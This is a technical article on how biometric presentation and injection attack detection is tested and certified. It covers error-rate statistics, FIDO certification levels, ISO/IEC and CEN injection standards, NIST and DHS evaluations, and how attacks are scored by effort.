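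Still, the ten species are not a random sample, whatever the value of ρ. According to the identity verification company Persona (2026), the level at which Idemia passed requires at least ten instruments and two injection methods, so the laboratory chose ten to meet a rule. The 26% figure is too high if the laboratory chose the most dangerous species it could find, but even 26% may be too low if it chose familiar ones that the developer had already trained against. No sampling argument covers attack methods that do not exist yet, because nobody can sample them.

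ISO/IEC reaches much the same conclusion about fake fingerprints. A tester could define tens of thousands of species by varying the material, thickness, moisture and age. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to a new material. An APCER above zero proves only that the attack can work. The standard adds that another tester may get a higher or lower APCER with the same species, since skill affects the outcome.

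Neither bound predicts how often Idemia's software will fail. The pooled figure is useful mainly as a limit on what the test could have shown under the most favourable assumptions. Even if every assumption holds, these 900 attempts don't support a vendor's claim of a failure rate below 0.33%.

The error rate among legitimate users is also uncertain. Two errors in 300 is 0.67%, and the exact upper bound is 2.1%. Biometric Update calls this a false rejection rate, though if the software mistook the two users for attacks, the ISO/IEC term would be BPCER. For bona fide presentations, ISO/IEC recommends a sample large enough to satisfy the "rule of 30", which says that a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At Idemia's observed rate, that would take about 4,500 transactions.

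### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The table takes the calculation used earlier for the bank's three-try sessions, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k independent attempts, and applies it to two of the bounds above:

| Attempts | At 0.33% each | At 3.3% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 15% |
| 50 | 15% | 81% |
| 200 | 49% | 99.9% |
| 900 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The test therefore cannot rule out that someone with 200 tries would have about an even chance of getting in, though the true chance could be far lower, or zero. To bring the upper bound for 200 tries below 5% by testing alone, a laboratory would need about 11,700 independent attempts without a success.

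Limiting the number of tries is much easier. In October 2017, the FIDO Alliance's drafters set the limit at five, which at 0.33% per try leaves the attacker a 1.7% chance. But a limit on each account does not stop an attacker who tries 200 accounts once each and doesn't care which one he enters. This matters most for injection attacks, because a script can submit 200 videos overnight, while holding a mask up to a phone 200 times takes a person a long day. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites experts from the European Association for Biometrics, who call presentation attacks manual and small in scale and warn that an attacker who can push false data into a system can repeat the process in volume.

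Independence is again the weak assumption, and without it the attacker's chances may be lower or higher. If the 0.33% arises because the software handles 1 customer's face in 300 badly, and an attack on that customer always works, then 200 tries against one account are no better than a single try. One try against each of 200 accounts still has about a 50% chance of at least one success. If the 0.33% instead arises because 1 in 300 video files works every time, an attacker who finds such a file can keep using it until somebody notices.

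An attacker may also learn from failed attempts, for example when the system shows a message such as "move closer to the light". The formula does not account for this. ISO/IEC therefore requires test reports on verification to state how many presentations a transaction allows, what happens after the last failure, and which feedback messages the system shows.

### Differences between groups

Finding a group of users for whom the system works badly takes far more people than most attack tests include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

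n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, each counted once:

| Error rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 12% | about 100 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testers need few people to find a large gap in error rates between groups, but many to detect a doubling of a small rate, and the number rises as the system gets more accurate. If Idemia's software wrongly rejected 0.67% of one group and 1.33% of another, a tester would need about 3,500 people from each to detect the difference reliably. If 300 transactions split evenly among three groups produced two errors, both would fall in the same group about a third of the time by chance. A group with no errors in 100 transactions could still have a true error rate of up to 3%.

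Repeat visits by the same person do not make up for a shortage of people in a group. A tester who records ten logins by one woman learns a good deal about how the detector treats her but little about how it treats other women of her age. ISO/IEC requires reports to give the number of individuals as well as the number of presentations, which lets readers check how much a sample relies on repeat visits.

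The attacks also need splitting by victim group, since a detector may miss masks of dark-skinned faces more often than masks of pale ones. Dividing the suite with six species and 150 attempts of each among four groups leaves 24 combinations with 37 or 38 attempts each. Even if every attack in one of these combinations failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be nearly 8%.

False match rates are even harder to estimate, because the people most likely to match are often of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry. If FIDO's 245 subjects were divided into five groups of 49, each group would contain only 1,176 pairs. If none of those pairs matched, the rule of three would support a false match rate of about 1 in 400 within the group, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole sample. To support 1 in 10,000 within every group, the sample would need 245 people in each, or 1,225 in total.

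In April 2024, the FIDO Alliance added an optional evaluation of demographic differences to its rules. Given these numbers, a laboratory might understandably hesitate to make it compulsory. It would be cheaper to measure BPCER and false matches on large numbers of ordinary volunteers, who need no masks or deepfakes, and to reserve the attack attempts for the groups whose results look worst. The tester should choose which groups to compare before seeing any results, since even five groups make ten pairs and some may differ by chance.

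## Testing physical attacks in the laboratory

Physical attacks are slow to test because someone has to make every print and mask and hold it in front of the sensor. A laboratory can make perhaps a few thousand attempts and has to decide how to use them. Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's requirements, from January 2025, sets the number of victims, attack species and attempts, and the results a product needs in order to pass.

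### Two programmes and six levels

FIDO runs two certification programmes. Component certification covers the biometric part of a log-in device, such as a phone's fingerprint reader. Face verification certification, which FIDO added in April 2024, covers software that compares a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. Accredited laboratories run the tests for both.

| Level | People in the matching test | False accept limit | False reject limit | IAPAR limit |
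|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per species |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per species |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per species |
| Face verification 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall |
| Face verification 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall |

At the last level, the limit is 5% if the software receives the document photograph electronically, for example from a passport chip, and 7% if it works from a picture of the document.

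The plus sign is easy to misread. BioLevel 1+ has a far stricter false accept limit than BioLevel 1 but allows just as many successful attacks, so a buyer who worries about masks should prefer BioLevel 2 to 1+. (A later paragraph in the requirements assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead. The table is probably right, because the 25 people at BioLevel 2 form only 300 pairs, far too few to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.)

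The attack limits used to be much looser. Under the January 2018 draft, a product could pass if it kept most species below 20% and every species below 50%. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and the 15% tier a year later.

### Enrolment and attack instruments

Fifteen volunteers act as the victims. Each of three age groups must make up 25% to 40% of them, or four to six people, which is too few to show whether attacks on older users succeed more often. FIDO's optional demographic evaluation doesn't measure this either, because it covers only false rejects.

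The volunteers enrol by following the vendor's instructions, without help from laboratory staff. For face verification, the staff photograph each volunteer's identity document and use the portrait as the reference. They also collect what an attacker might obtain, such as a photograph, a video or a fingerprint left on a surface. FIDO excludes fingerprint moulds that a volunteer makes by pressing a finger into silicone, presumably because few real victims would cooperate.

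The laboratory then makes one attack instrument for each species and volunteer, and checks that it resembles the victim closely enough to pass for them. One way is to try it on another system that has no attack detector. Without this check, rejecting a botched mask would count as a success for the product.

Deepfakes need the same check. At a FIDO conference in October 2026, Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described a face-swapping app that matched every frame of the target video. Another app looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements, and none of its frames matched. She also said that in most of the benchmark datasets used to train detectors, the fakes did not match the person they were meant to imitate, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics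 certification changes* (2026).

### Choosing attacks by difficulty

FIDO sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they require, and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data. An attack is assigned the highest level it reaches on any of these factors.

| Level | Time and skill | Face | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, layman | Printed or displayed photographs, cheap deepfakes from one photograph | Paper prints |
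| B | Up to a week, proficient | Paper masks, displayed videos, cheap deepfakes from several images | Casts in gelatin or silicone |
| C | Over a week, expert | Silicone or theatrical masks, 3D-printed faces, sophisticated deepfakes | 3D-printed fingers |

The laboratory chooses six species from Level A and eight from Level B. It leaves out Level C because the test is meant for attacks that need little expertise. FIDO expects the ratings to change as knowledge of an attack spreads, and some may already be out of date. The overview still places a "sophisticated voice synthesizer" at Level C, for example, although good voice cloning no longer takes an expert.

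At least four of the Level B species must suit the product's technology. For example, many screens don't display a face that an infrared camera can use, so a phone with such a camera would too easily pass a test made up of screen replays.

Fourteen species may be less varied than they sound, because FIDO counts each make and model of printer, phone, tablet or monitor as a separate species. In principle, a laboratory could use photographs from six different printers as all six Level A species. This is unlikely, because FIDO has to approve the test plan and keep laboratories roughly equivalent.

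Simpler attacks can work better than difficult ones. BixeLab tested Aware's face software at three levels of difficulty, and no attack succeeded at the upper two. Aware said detection improved as the attacks became more sophisticated, according to Biometric Update's *Aware passes Level 3 biometric liveness evaluation by BixeLab*. This implies that some of the simplest attacks got through, though the announcement gives no number.

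### Running and scoring 2,100 attacks

With 14 species and 15 volunteers, the laboratory needs 210 attack instruments. A tester presents each one in ten transactions, varying the presentation a little as an attacker would. This makes 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in all. Each transaction can include several attempts, up to the vendor's limit, and should end within 30 seconds. Laboratories normally switch off any limit on the number of transactions so the system does not lock them out.

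The threshold stays fixed throughout the attack test and must be the one used to measure false accepts and false rejects, so a vendor can't make the system stricter just for this test. An attack succeeds only if the system accepts it. If the camera fails to capture a usable face, the attack counts as failed.

To meet the 7% limit, a product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attacks in each species. The 15% limit allows 22. In face verification, a product may also accept no more than 84 of all 2,100 attacks. The bank's app from the earlier example accepted 4.6% of screen replays, which would satisfy the limit for one species. If it accepted 4.6% of attacks in every species, it would exceed the overall limit.

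FIDO is more lenient about attacks than about ordinary errors. It requires the upper bound at 80% confidence to stay below the limit for false accepts and false rejects, but considers only the observed rate for attacks. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks passes with an observed rate of 6.7%, although the 95% upper bound is about 11%. If the 80% rule applied to attacks, the product could accept only seven. Both figures are optimistic, because the tester uses each of the 15 instruments ten times.

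FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits because results vary from test to test. For example, a product with a true acceptance rate of 4% for attacks of every species has only about a 57% chance of accepting no more than 10 of 150 attacks for each of the 14 species, assuming independent attempts.

The evidence is weaker still when the system doesn't react at all to a certain material, because the laboratory may then stop after three instruments and record an IAPAR of 0%. Even if it has made all 30 transactions with those instruments, 30 failed attacks give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the IAPAR, which is above the 7% limit.

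### What the report contains

The laboratory reports the IAPAR and sample size, and gives the result for the most successful species separately. It also describes the staff's experience, how they made the instruments, and which feedback messages the system showed. A separate log records every interaction with the product, including sensor cleaning.

The vendor receives the report first, then FIDO. The laboratory may not give it to anyone else, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for it. For log-in devices, the certificate shows the level reached and the IAPAR limit for that level, but not whether the product accepted ten paper masks out of 150 or none.

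### Injection attacks and version 5.0

Version 4.1 has few requirements for injection attacks. In the face verification programme, the vendor must document how the product protects itself against injected and replayed data, and the laboratory must check the documentation, but neither has to attempt an injection. FIDO says future drafts may include penetration testing.

Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the test laboratory Ingenium, argues that injection tests need to go beyond a checklist or "desk-based review", a phrase that fairly describes FIDO's current rule. His company sells such tests, but the criticism is reasonable because a description of a defence is weak evidence of how well it works. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026) also reports that FIDO has added injection requirements to its component certification. Version 4.1 does not support this, because it limits its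 injection rule to face verification. Allgrove may have meant the face verification programme or a later version.

At the October 2026 conference, Schuckers outlined changes in version 5.0 of the face verification requirements. According to Biometric Update, FIDO will test more people at Level 2 and lower the limits for false accepts and false rejects. These changes concern matching, and the report mentions no new attack species, no lower IAPAR limit and no injection test. It also gives no figures for the new limits.

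Version 5.0 does not appear to be public yet. In August 2026, the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active, so the numbers above are the latest available.

### Other minimum requirements

A laboratory testing phones and other mobile devices can also follow the final draft of ISO/IEC 30107-4, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4* (2023). The draft raises the recommended minimum from three species to six, compared with FIDO's 14. According to the draft, the short development schedules of mobile products can leave little time for testing.

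The standard covers only impostors, and requires tests of the complete device because outsiders usually cannot access a phone's components. It excludes devices whose biometric recognition happens entirely on a remote server, as it may in a bank's selfie check. The standard also includes FIDO's requirements as an alternative procedure. A product whose vendor cites ISO/IEC 30107-4 may therefore have been tested against 14 species or only six, so a buyer should ask how many were used.

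The broader standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, leaves important evaluation rules to each laboratory. Kévin Carta, director of the test laboratory CLR Labs, said this is why the European standards body ETSI chose ISO/IEC 19989-3 instead for remote identity checks (Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*).

In the United States, NIST's digital identity guidelines for online services, SP 800-63-4, require an independent evaluation of biometric systems, according to Schuckers, and FIDO wants its certificate to serve that purpose. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the latest revision also introduced requirements for injection attack detection. A provider that has to show its injection defences work will probably need more evidence than a version 4.1 certificate, since FIDO's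 laboratories check those defences only on paper.

### NIST's test of 82 detectors

FIDO tests one complete product at a time and publishes little about the result, whereas in 2023 NIST compared 82 prototype detectors from 45 developers on the same images (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). NIST used ordinary still images and videos that it had withheld from developers. The detectors could not use depth sensors or infrared light, or prompt a person to turn their head.

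The test used five types of attack for impersonation and nine for concealment, which NIST called "evasion". All 82 detectors were tested on impersonation and 27 of them also on concealment, according to a passage from the report that Aware quoted in a press release. The attacks ranged from photographs held up to the camera to elaborate masks of another person's face. The concealment attacks also included ordinary protective masks, such as an N95 covering part of the face.

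Several developers' detectors worked well against printed and replayed photographs, protective masks and flexible silicone masks. For some other types of attack, every detector had high error rates. Ngan told NIST that some developers' detectors could catch two or three types, but none caught them all. The failures are more worrying because descriptions of all the attacks were public, so developers could have prepared for them.

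NIST also combined the results of four of the best detectors in the impersonation task, and the combination did better than any of the four alone. This would be expected if the detectors made mistakes on different images, because combining them would not help with a mask that all four missed.

*Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, concluded that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most fakes. That may be true if most attackers use printed photographs or screens. Ngan was more cautious, saying that only a small percentage of developers could realistically claim to detect certain attacks with software.

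These results are now three years old, and NIST does not seem to have published newer ones for attack detection. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a conference presentation from April 2025, still included attack detection in its list of NIST's face benchmarks. NIST has since changed its requirements for matching software. Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow* reports that, to enter NIST's database search test, developers must now first show that their software rejects no more than 2.5% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of one in a million.

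Test laboratories report that attack detection has since improved. Carta said in October 2026 that the best systems now detect screens very well, and Allgrove calls presentation attack detection fairly mature. Both work for laboratories that test injection defences and so have a commercial interest in presenting injection as the next problem. But some vendors' perfect scores in recent tests also suggest that detection has improved, at least for attacks that laboratories commonly use.

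### Homeland Security's tests and unknown attacks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests remote identity checks, in which people send a selfie and a picture of an identity document. It ran a series called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, followed by the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* notes that such tests serve particular government uses and do not lead to a certificate.

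For the rally, DHS assembled genuine and fraudulent identity documents. Aware announced that it was one of five vendors that met all of DHS's high performance goals in the part of the test that compared selfies with documents. It was also one of three vendors whose software extracted a usable face from every selfie and document. These results are about matching, so they don't show whether any of the five vendors' software could detect a mask. DHS is preparing a second rally.

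FIDO requires laboratories to send vendors the recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". This helps make the test repeatable and lets the vendor object to a poor method, but it also lets the vendor train a detector on the same kinds of mask. Odin, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, also used attacks that the developers did not know beforehand, which is closer to what a deployed product will face.

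Secrecy is hard to sustain because a laboratory can use an unknown attack only once or twice before developers learn about it, and then the laboratory has to invent another. FIDO could get some of the benefit of secrecy by keeping, say, two of its 14 species secret and changing them every year.

### What the laboratory adds, and what it costs

A laboratory test includes physical details that a simulator can only approximate. Printers differ in how their ink reflects infrared light. Gelatin fingers degrade with use, so the staff may have to make new ones during the test. The camera adjusts automatically, the app prompts the person to move closer, and the tester's hand shakes. Any of these can determine whether an attack works, which may be why the patterned glasses in Yang and colleagues' study did worse on real volunteers than in the simulator.

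Live testing also covers defences that react to the person in front of the camera. For example, a product might flash coloured light at the face and check the reflection. NIST's archived images could not test this, because a recording cannot show the reflection of a new light.

Physical testing in the laboratory covers only a small and narrow sample. At 30 seconds each, 2,100 transactions take 17.5 hours, not counting the time to make 210 instruments, some of which take days to produce. FIDO advertises at least 10,000 tests for each face verification certificate, but only 2,100 of them are attacks under the standard plan. Yang and colleagues' simulator rendered many times more images for one test, and the UniAttackData+ library covers thousands of people, compared with FIDO's 15.

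In 2021 FIDO cut the number of volunteers from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. With the six Level A species, this reduced the total number of instruments from 300 to 210. The change makes sense if detectors differ more in how they handle materials than faces, but it leaves even less chance of finding a group of people whose masks work unusually well.

Simulation could help the laboratory choose the conditions for its limited number of attempts. A tester might render a paper mask at hundreds of angles and under many kinds of light, find the conditions in which the detector's score comes closest to the threshold, and then test a real mask under those conditions. The reported IAPAR would still come only from real attacks. The laboratory would have to report these targeted attempts separately from the standard 150, because choosing the worst conditions raises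 the attack success rate and makes products harder to compare.

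## Testing injected media and rating attacks by effort

All 2,100 attacks in FIDO's standard plan go through the product's own camera. Injected data bypass the camera, so they lack the reflections and screen patterns that reveal many presentation attacks. A product could therefore pass FIDO's attack test and still accept injected video.

Injected video also loses little or no quality on its way into the system (Carta, 2025, *Injection attack*). The analyst Alan Goode thinks fraudsters turned to injection partly because presentation attack detection had improved, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* (IAD stands for injection attack detection).

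Nobody seems to have a reliable count of injection attacks. Goode forecasts more than 300 million in 2028, while Biometric Update, citing the same market report, expects more than 4 billion by 2028. The figures may cover different periods or count different things. Carta quotes a 783% rise in 2024, but that number comes from iProov, which sells protection against these attacks.

### Instrument and method

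An injection attack needs a false sample, the attack instrument, and a technical route for getting it into the system, the injection method. ISO/IEC's first working draft of a future standard, ISO/IEC 25456, calls each combination of a method and an instrument species an attack type. It sorts the two parts as follows:

| Part | Class | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Unmodified sample | Recording from an earlier session, several recordings joined together |
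| Instrument | Modified sample | Deepfake video or synthesised voice, prepared in advance or made live |
| Instrument | Artificial sample | Face or fingerprint image from a generative model |
| Method | False capture device | Software or hardware virtual camera, external capture card, phone emulator |
| Method | Replacement in transit | Function hooking, man-in-the-middle attack |

Testers have to record the combination because different defences stop the two parts. A defence against methods might detect an emulator or a virtual camera. A defence against instruments might look for blurring around the mouth, or ask the user to turn his head and check the response. Suppose a product gives these invented results:

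| Instrument | Through a virtual camera | Through function hooking |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed video | Stopped, virtual camera detected | Stopped, requested head movement missing |
| Live face swap | Stopped, virtual camera detected | Accepted |

The face swap worked as soon as the tester found a way to deliver it without the virtual camera. A tester who used only the virtual camera would have recorded two failed instruments and might have concluded that the product resists face swaps.

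The available attack methods depend on the platform. An attacker on a computer can choose from many programs that imitate a camera, while attacking a phone usually takes more skill. Biometric Update cites Chris Allgrove of Ingenium as saying that Apple devices are vulnerable too, but most attacks target Android. A vendor's result for one platform therefore doesn't carry over to another.

The ISO/IEC draft recommends that products defend against both methods and instruments. Defences against methods usually depend on cryptography, because an app has no other sure way to tell whether its data came from the real camera. But the draft doesn't cover how to evaluate cryptographic mechanisms, so a buyer needs separate evidence for those. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics think cryptographic protection could be built into camera firmware, but they don't expect it to become mandatory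 soon.

Random challenges are a common defence against attack instruments. If an app asks users to look left and right in either order, an attacker can prepare a video for each order. If it picks three of six movements in a random order, the attacker needs 120 videos (6 × 5 × 4). The draft suggests that having more than a hundred possible sequences can rule out attacks prepared in advance, which tend to be the best because the attacker has time to remove their flaws. The attacker would then have to alter the video live, which usually leaves more visible defects. That argument dates from April 2025, and better live face-swapping software would weaken it.

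### The European specification and the international draft

Laboratories currently test against CEN/TS 18099, which CEN, the European standards body, published in November 2024. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, CEN's members are to comment on whether it should become a full European standard, and the Slovak edition gives a deadline of November 2026 for comments.

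Some vendors and laboratories cite "CEN/TS 18099:2025", which is probably the 2024 text under a later date, because national standards bodies republish the European text under their own dates. The 2025 Slovenian edition is identical to the 2024 text, and the 2025 German edition is a translation of it. The Swedish edition is dated 2026 but is probably also the same text, since it has 37 pages like the Slovenian one.

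ISO/IEC 25456 is meant to build on the European specification and apply worldwide. The first working draft is dated 14 April 2025, and the comment period closed on 6 June. ISO/IEC still listed the project at that stage in June 2026, and no later draft appears to be public. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the proposal that started the project, set milestones running to July 2027. In February 2026, Allgrove estimated that the project would take almost two more years, which would mean around the start of 2028.

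The rules below come from the April 2025 draft and may change. The European specification probably has the same levels, because the text attached to the 2024 proposal contains the same table of levels as the draft and has almost the same outline as the specification. The European Association for Biometrics expects the final standard to keep rating attacks by difficulty. Its experts also report discussions about a minimum list of injection methods, which the draft lacks.

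### What the laboratory has to do

The test starts with a document called the security target. It defines the target of evaluation (the exact product, version and configuration under test), what the product protects, which threats the laboratory will consider, and which defences should stop them. The developer can write it, or the laboratory can with the developer's help. Before testing, the laboratory must check that the document covers all existing threats.

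Developers who write their own security targets might leave out attacks that worry them. At the two upper levels, the draft therefore requires the laboratory to include instruments and methods that the document does not list.

| Level | Instrument species | Injection methods | Working time | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre | Up to 19 points |
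| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | Any practical attack |

The points measure the effort an attack requires. At the Basic level, the developer can simply declare that the product meets the requirements, so the product may never have been tested against an injection attack.

The working time includes writing the security target, making the instruments, testing and reporting. With the minimum number of species, a laboratory has 2.5 days per species at Substantial and two at High. A laboratory may therefore test more species at High than at Substantial but examine each less thoroughly, unless it spends more than the minimum time.

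The draft is also inconsistent about the number of attacks. One clause requires at least 10 attack types at both upper levels, while the table requires 10 or 15 species. Ten species and two methods give 20 possible combinations, and 15 species and three methods give 45. The table sets no minimum number of combinations, so a laboratory could use one method for nearly all its instruments and the second just once.

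The laboratory first tries to inject something simple. If none of its injection methods works in the time available, it need not make the attack instruments, and the product can pass without anyone having tested its deepfake detector. David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta defends the general approach in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, arguing that it doesn't matter which part of a system stops an attack as long as something does. That is reasonable for judging the version tested, but if an attacker later finds a new way to inject media, the buyer has no evidence of how well the deepfake detector works.

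The laboratory also runs at least 300 legitimate transactions. The share of rejected users must correspond to the figure in the security target, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%, or 45 of the 300. FIDO's limits for false rejects are stricter, at 5% to 7%. A product that readily rejects suspicious sessions could therefore stay within the injection draft's recommended maximum but fail FIDO's test.

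The laboratory reports BPCER for a detector tested alone and the false non-match rate for a complete system. However, the draft defines the false non-match rate with the BPCER formula, which counts only users whom the system mistook for attackers and leaves out those rejected by the matcher. This is presumably a copying mistake that a later draft will correct.

### Points for effort

If an attack works, the laboratory calculates its attack potential by adding up points for seven factors in two phases, a method the draft adapts from one for rating attacks on smart cards. The discovery phase covers the effort of creating the attack and getting it to work for the first time, and the exploitation phase covers the effort of repeating it under real conditions. The European specification calls the first phase "identification", but the draft uses "discovery" because "identification" also means searching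 a biometric database.

| Factor | Range | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to more than 25 working days | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | Layperson to experts in several unrelated fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public to closely guarded information | 0–6 | 0–5 |
| Equipment | Ordinary to several custom-made devices | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Access to the product | Easy to difficult | 0–4 | 0–4 |
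| Access to the victim's biometrics | Not needed or easy to difficult | 0–8 | 0–8 |
| Scrutiny | Nobody watching to a remote operator watching | 0–2 | 0–3 |

The sum places the attack in one of five bands:

| Points | Band |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rating |
| 10–19 | Basic |
| 20–29 | Enhanced Basic |
| 30–39 | Moderate/Substantial |
| 40 and above | High |

The laboratory can also leave an attack out of the bands by calling it "not practical", for example because the equipment costs far more than an attacker could gain or because a guard stands beside the user.

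Separating the phases lets a developer help the laboratory without making attacks look easier than they are. The developer might supply source code or turn off a defence to speed up the search. If an attack depended on that help, the laboratory adds points for knowledge or access, because a real attacker would have to obtain the same advantage. In the exploitation phase, the attacker has only the information and tools from the discovery phase.

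The type of biometric can change the score. Access to a victim's face or voice adds no points, since recordings are often online. An iris image that requires special equipment and the victim's cooperation adds eight points in each phase where the attacker needs it. Two technically similar attacks can therefore differ by 16 points, more than the width of a band.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank also opens accounts online by comparing a video of the applicant with the photograph in an identity document. The check is fully automatic, and applicants can try as often as they like. The vendor sells the software only to companies. A laboratory finds an injection attack that works and rates it with the draft's weights:

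| Factor | Discovery | Exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | Between three and seven working days to create, a few hours to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert to create it, a proficient person to repeat it |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | Public information is enough |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 | Specialised equipment in both phases |
| Access to the product | 2 | 0 | Not on sale to individuals, but no limit on tries |
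| Access to the victim's biometrics | 0 | 0 | Photographs are online |
| Scrutiny | 0 | 0 | Nobody is watching |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 21 points, Enhanced Basic |

If ordinary equipment later becomes good enough for the attack, the six points for equipment no longer apply. The total falls to 15, and the attack is rated Basic.

The product fails at the Substantial and High levels whether the attack is rated at 15 or 21 points, because both levels require it to resist attacks with either rating. The bank can still learn from the lower rating that more people could carry out the attack. For ratings closer to a level's limit, a six-point change could determine whether the product passes.

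Suppose a second attack scores 41. At the Substantial level, only attacks with up to 39 points count, so the product passes even though the attack defeated it repeatedly. The draft gives this case as an example and calls the remaining weakness a "residual risk". If the attack's specialised equipment became ordinary, the score would drop to 35, and the same product would fail a new test.

A buyer might never hear about the second attack, because the laboratory gives its report to the developer, who decides whether to publish it. Someone who sees only a Substantial certificate can't tell whether the High-rated attacks failed, succeeded or were never tried. The bank should ask for a list of every successful attack with its score.

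Yambay thinks the points help keep the method up to date, because a laboratory can lower an attack's rating as technology reduces the expertise needed or makes a victim's biometrics easier to obtain. Allgrove adds that online communities are making attacks easier by sharing instructions, and mentions one with 45,000 users. Neither names an attack whose rating has fallen, so the size of the effect is unknown.

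### One repeated success or a percentage

At the upper two levels, a product fails if one attack within the level's limit succeeds and the laboratory can repeat the success at least once. FIDO instead allows a product to accept up to 7% or 15% of the attacks in each species. The rules differ partly because biometrics specialists usually measure error rates, while security testers look for a weakness and judge how hard it is to use. ISO set up a joint working group for the new standard because injection concerns both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

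The argument for failing a product after one repeated success is that an attacker can easily copy an injection. A mask behaves a little differently each time someone holds it up, but software can deliver the same file again unchanged.

A product can meet FIDO's percentage limit for a species even if one attack within that species works reliably. For example, a laboratory presents each of 15 volunteers' masks in ten transactions. If the product accepts one volunteer's mask all ten times and rejects every other mask, its IAPAR is 10/150, or 6.7%, which is below the 7% limit. Under the injection draft's rule, an equivalent result would count as a reproducible attack, and the product would fail if the attack's score was low enough.

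The rule also saves work, because a laboratory doesn't need thousands of attempts to show that an attack works twice. It can spend that time looking for new weaknesses. Carta calls the approach "deterministic" and says it is meant to "ensure" that no vulnerability exists, but he puts "ensure" in quotation marks and warns that no system is invulnerable.

Percentages are also useful because they show whether a new version has improved, and they let a buyer compare products if the laboratories used similar attacks. They also treat occasional successes more consistently. If each attempt with a certain attack has an independent 1% chance of success, a laboratory that makes 50 attempts has about a 9% chance of seeing at least two successes, while one that makes 300 has about an 80% chance. The draft sets no number of attempts, so the laboratory that tests more is far more likely to fail the product,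 and a vendor who can choose a laboratory has a reason to avoid it.

Laboratories can also disagree about the rating. The attack with 41 points might have received seven of them for expertise in the discovery phase because the laboratory thought finding the attack required experts in two unrelated fields. If another laboratory thinks one expert would be enough, it gives five points instead, and the total falls to 39. The first laboratory would pass the product at Substantial and the second would fail it, even though they agree about what happened in the test.

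The limit on working time also means that an evaluation can miss relevant attacks. An attack that takes an expert six weeks to create but a proficient person an afternoon to repeat could score only 20 points (10 + 3 for time and 5 + 2 for expertise). It would count at the Substantial level, but a laboratory with 25 person-days for the whole evaluation would be unlikely to discover it. Criminals have no such deadline, and once one of them has created the attack, others can use it.

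For injection, the stricter rule seems better for deciding pass or fail, because a repeatable attack is a practical danger whatever its share of all attempts. The laboratory should still publish the number of attempts and successes for every combination of instrument and method, because readers can't judge how hard it tried without the number of attempts. The draft requires the laboratory to report how many instruments and attack types it used, but doesn't define an error rate for attacks.

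### Injection testing in 2026

Several laboratories now offer these tests. One is CLR Labs, the laboratory of Carta, who edited both the European specification and the ISO/IEC draft. CLR Labs certified Innovatrics' software at the High level, according to *CEN/TS 18099*, Biometric Update's index of its reports on the specification. ShareID and Identomat also have High-level certificates, and Identomat's covers its software for Apple phones.

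BixeLab has tested HyperVerge as well as Idemia, whose 900-attempt test was described earlier. Advance.AI announced in *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud* (2026) that it was one of only four vendors worldwide to have completed BixeLab's injection evaluation by June 2026. Other laboratories may have tested additional vendors.

iBeta began offering tests up to the High level in June 2026. Yambay gave the limits, from memory, as 39 points for Substantial and 49 for High. The first agrees with the ISO/IEC draft, but the draft has no upper limit for High. If iBeta does stop at 49, a product could pass its High-level test despite a successful attack with 50 points, which would count as a failure under the draft. Buyers should ask which limit a laboratory applied. A British certification body, ACCS, also plans to offer testing and certification, according to a headline from Biometric Update.

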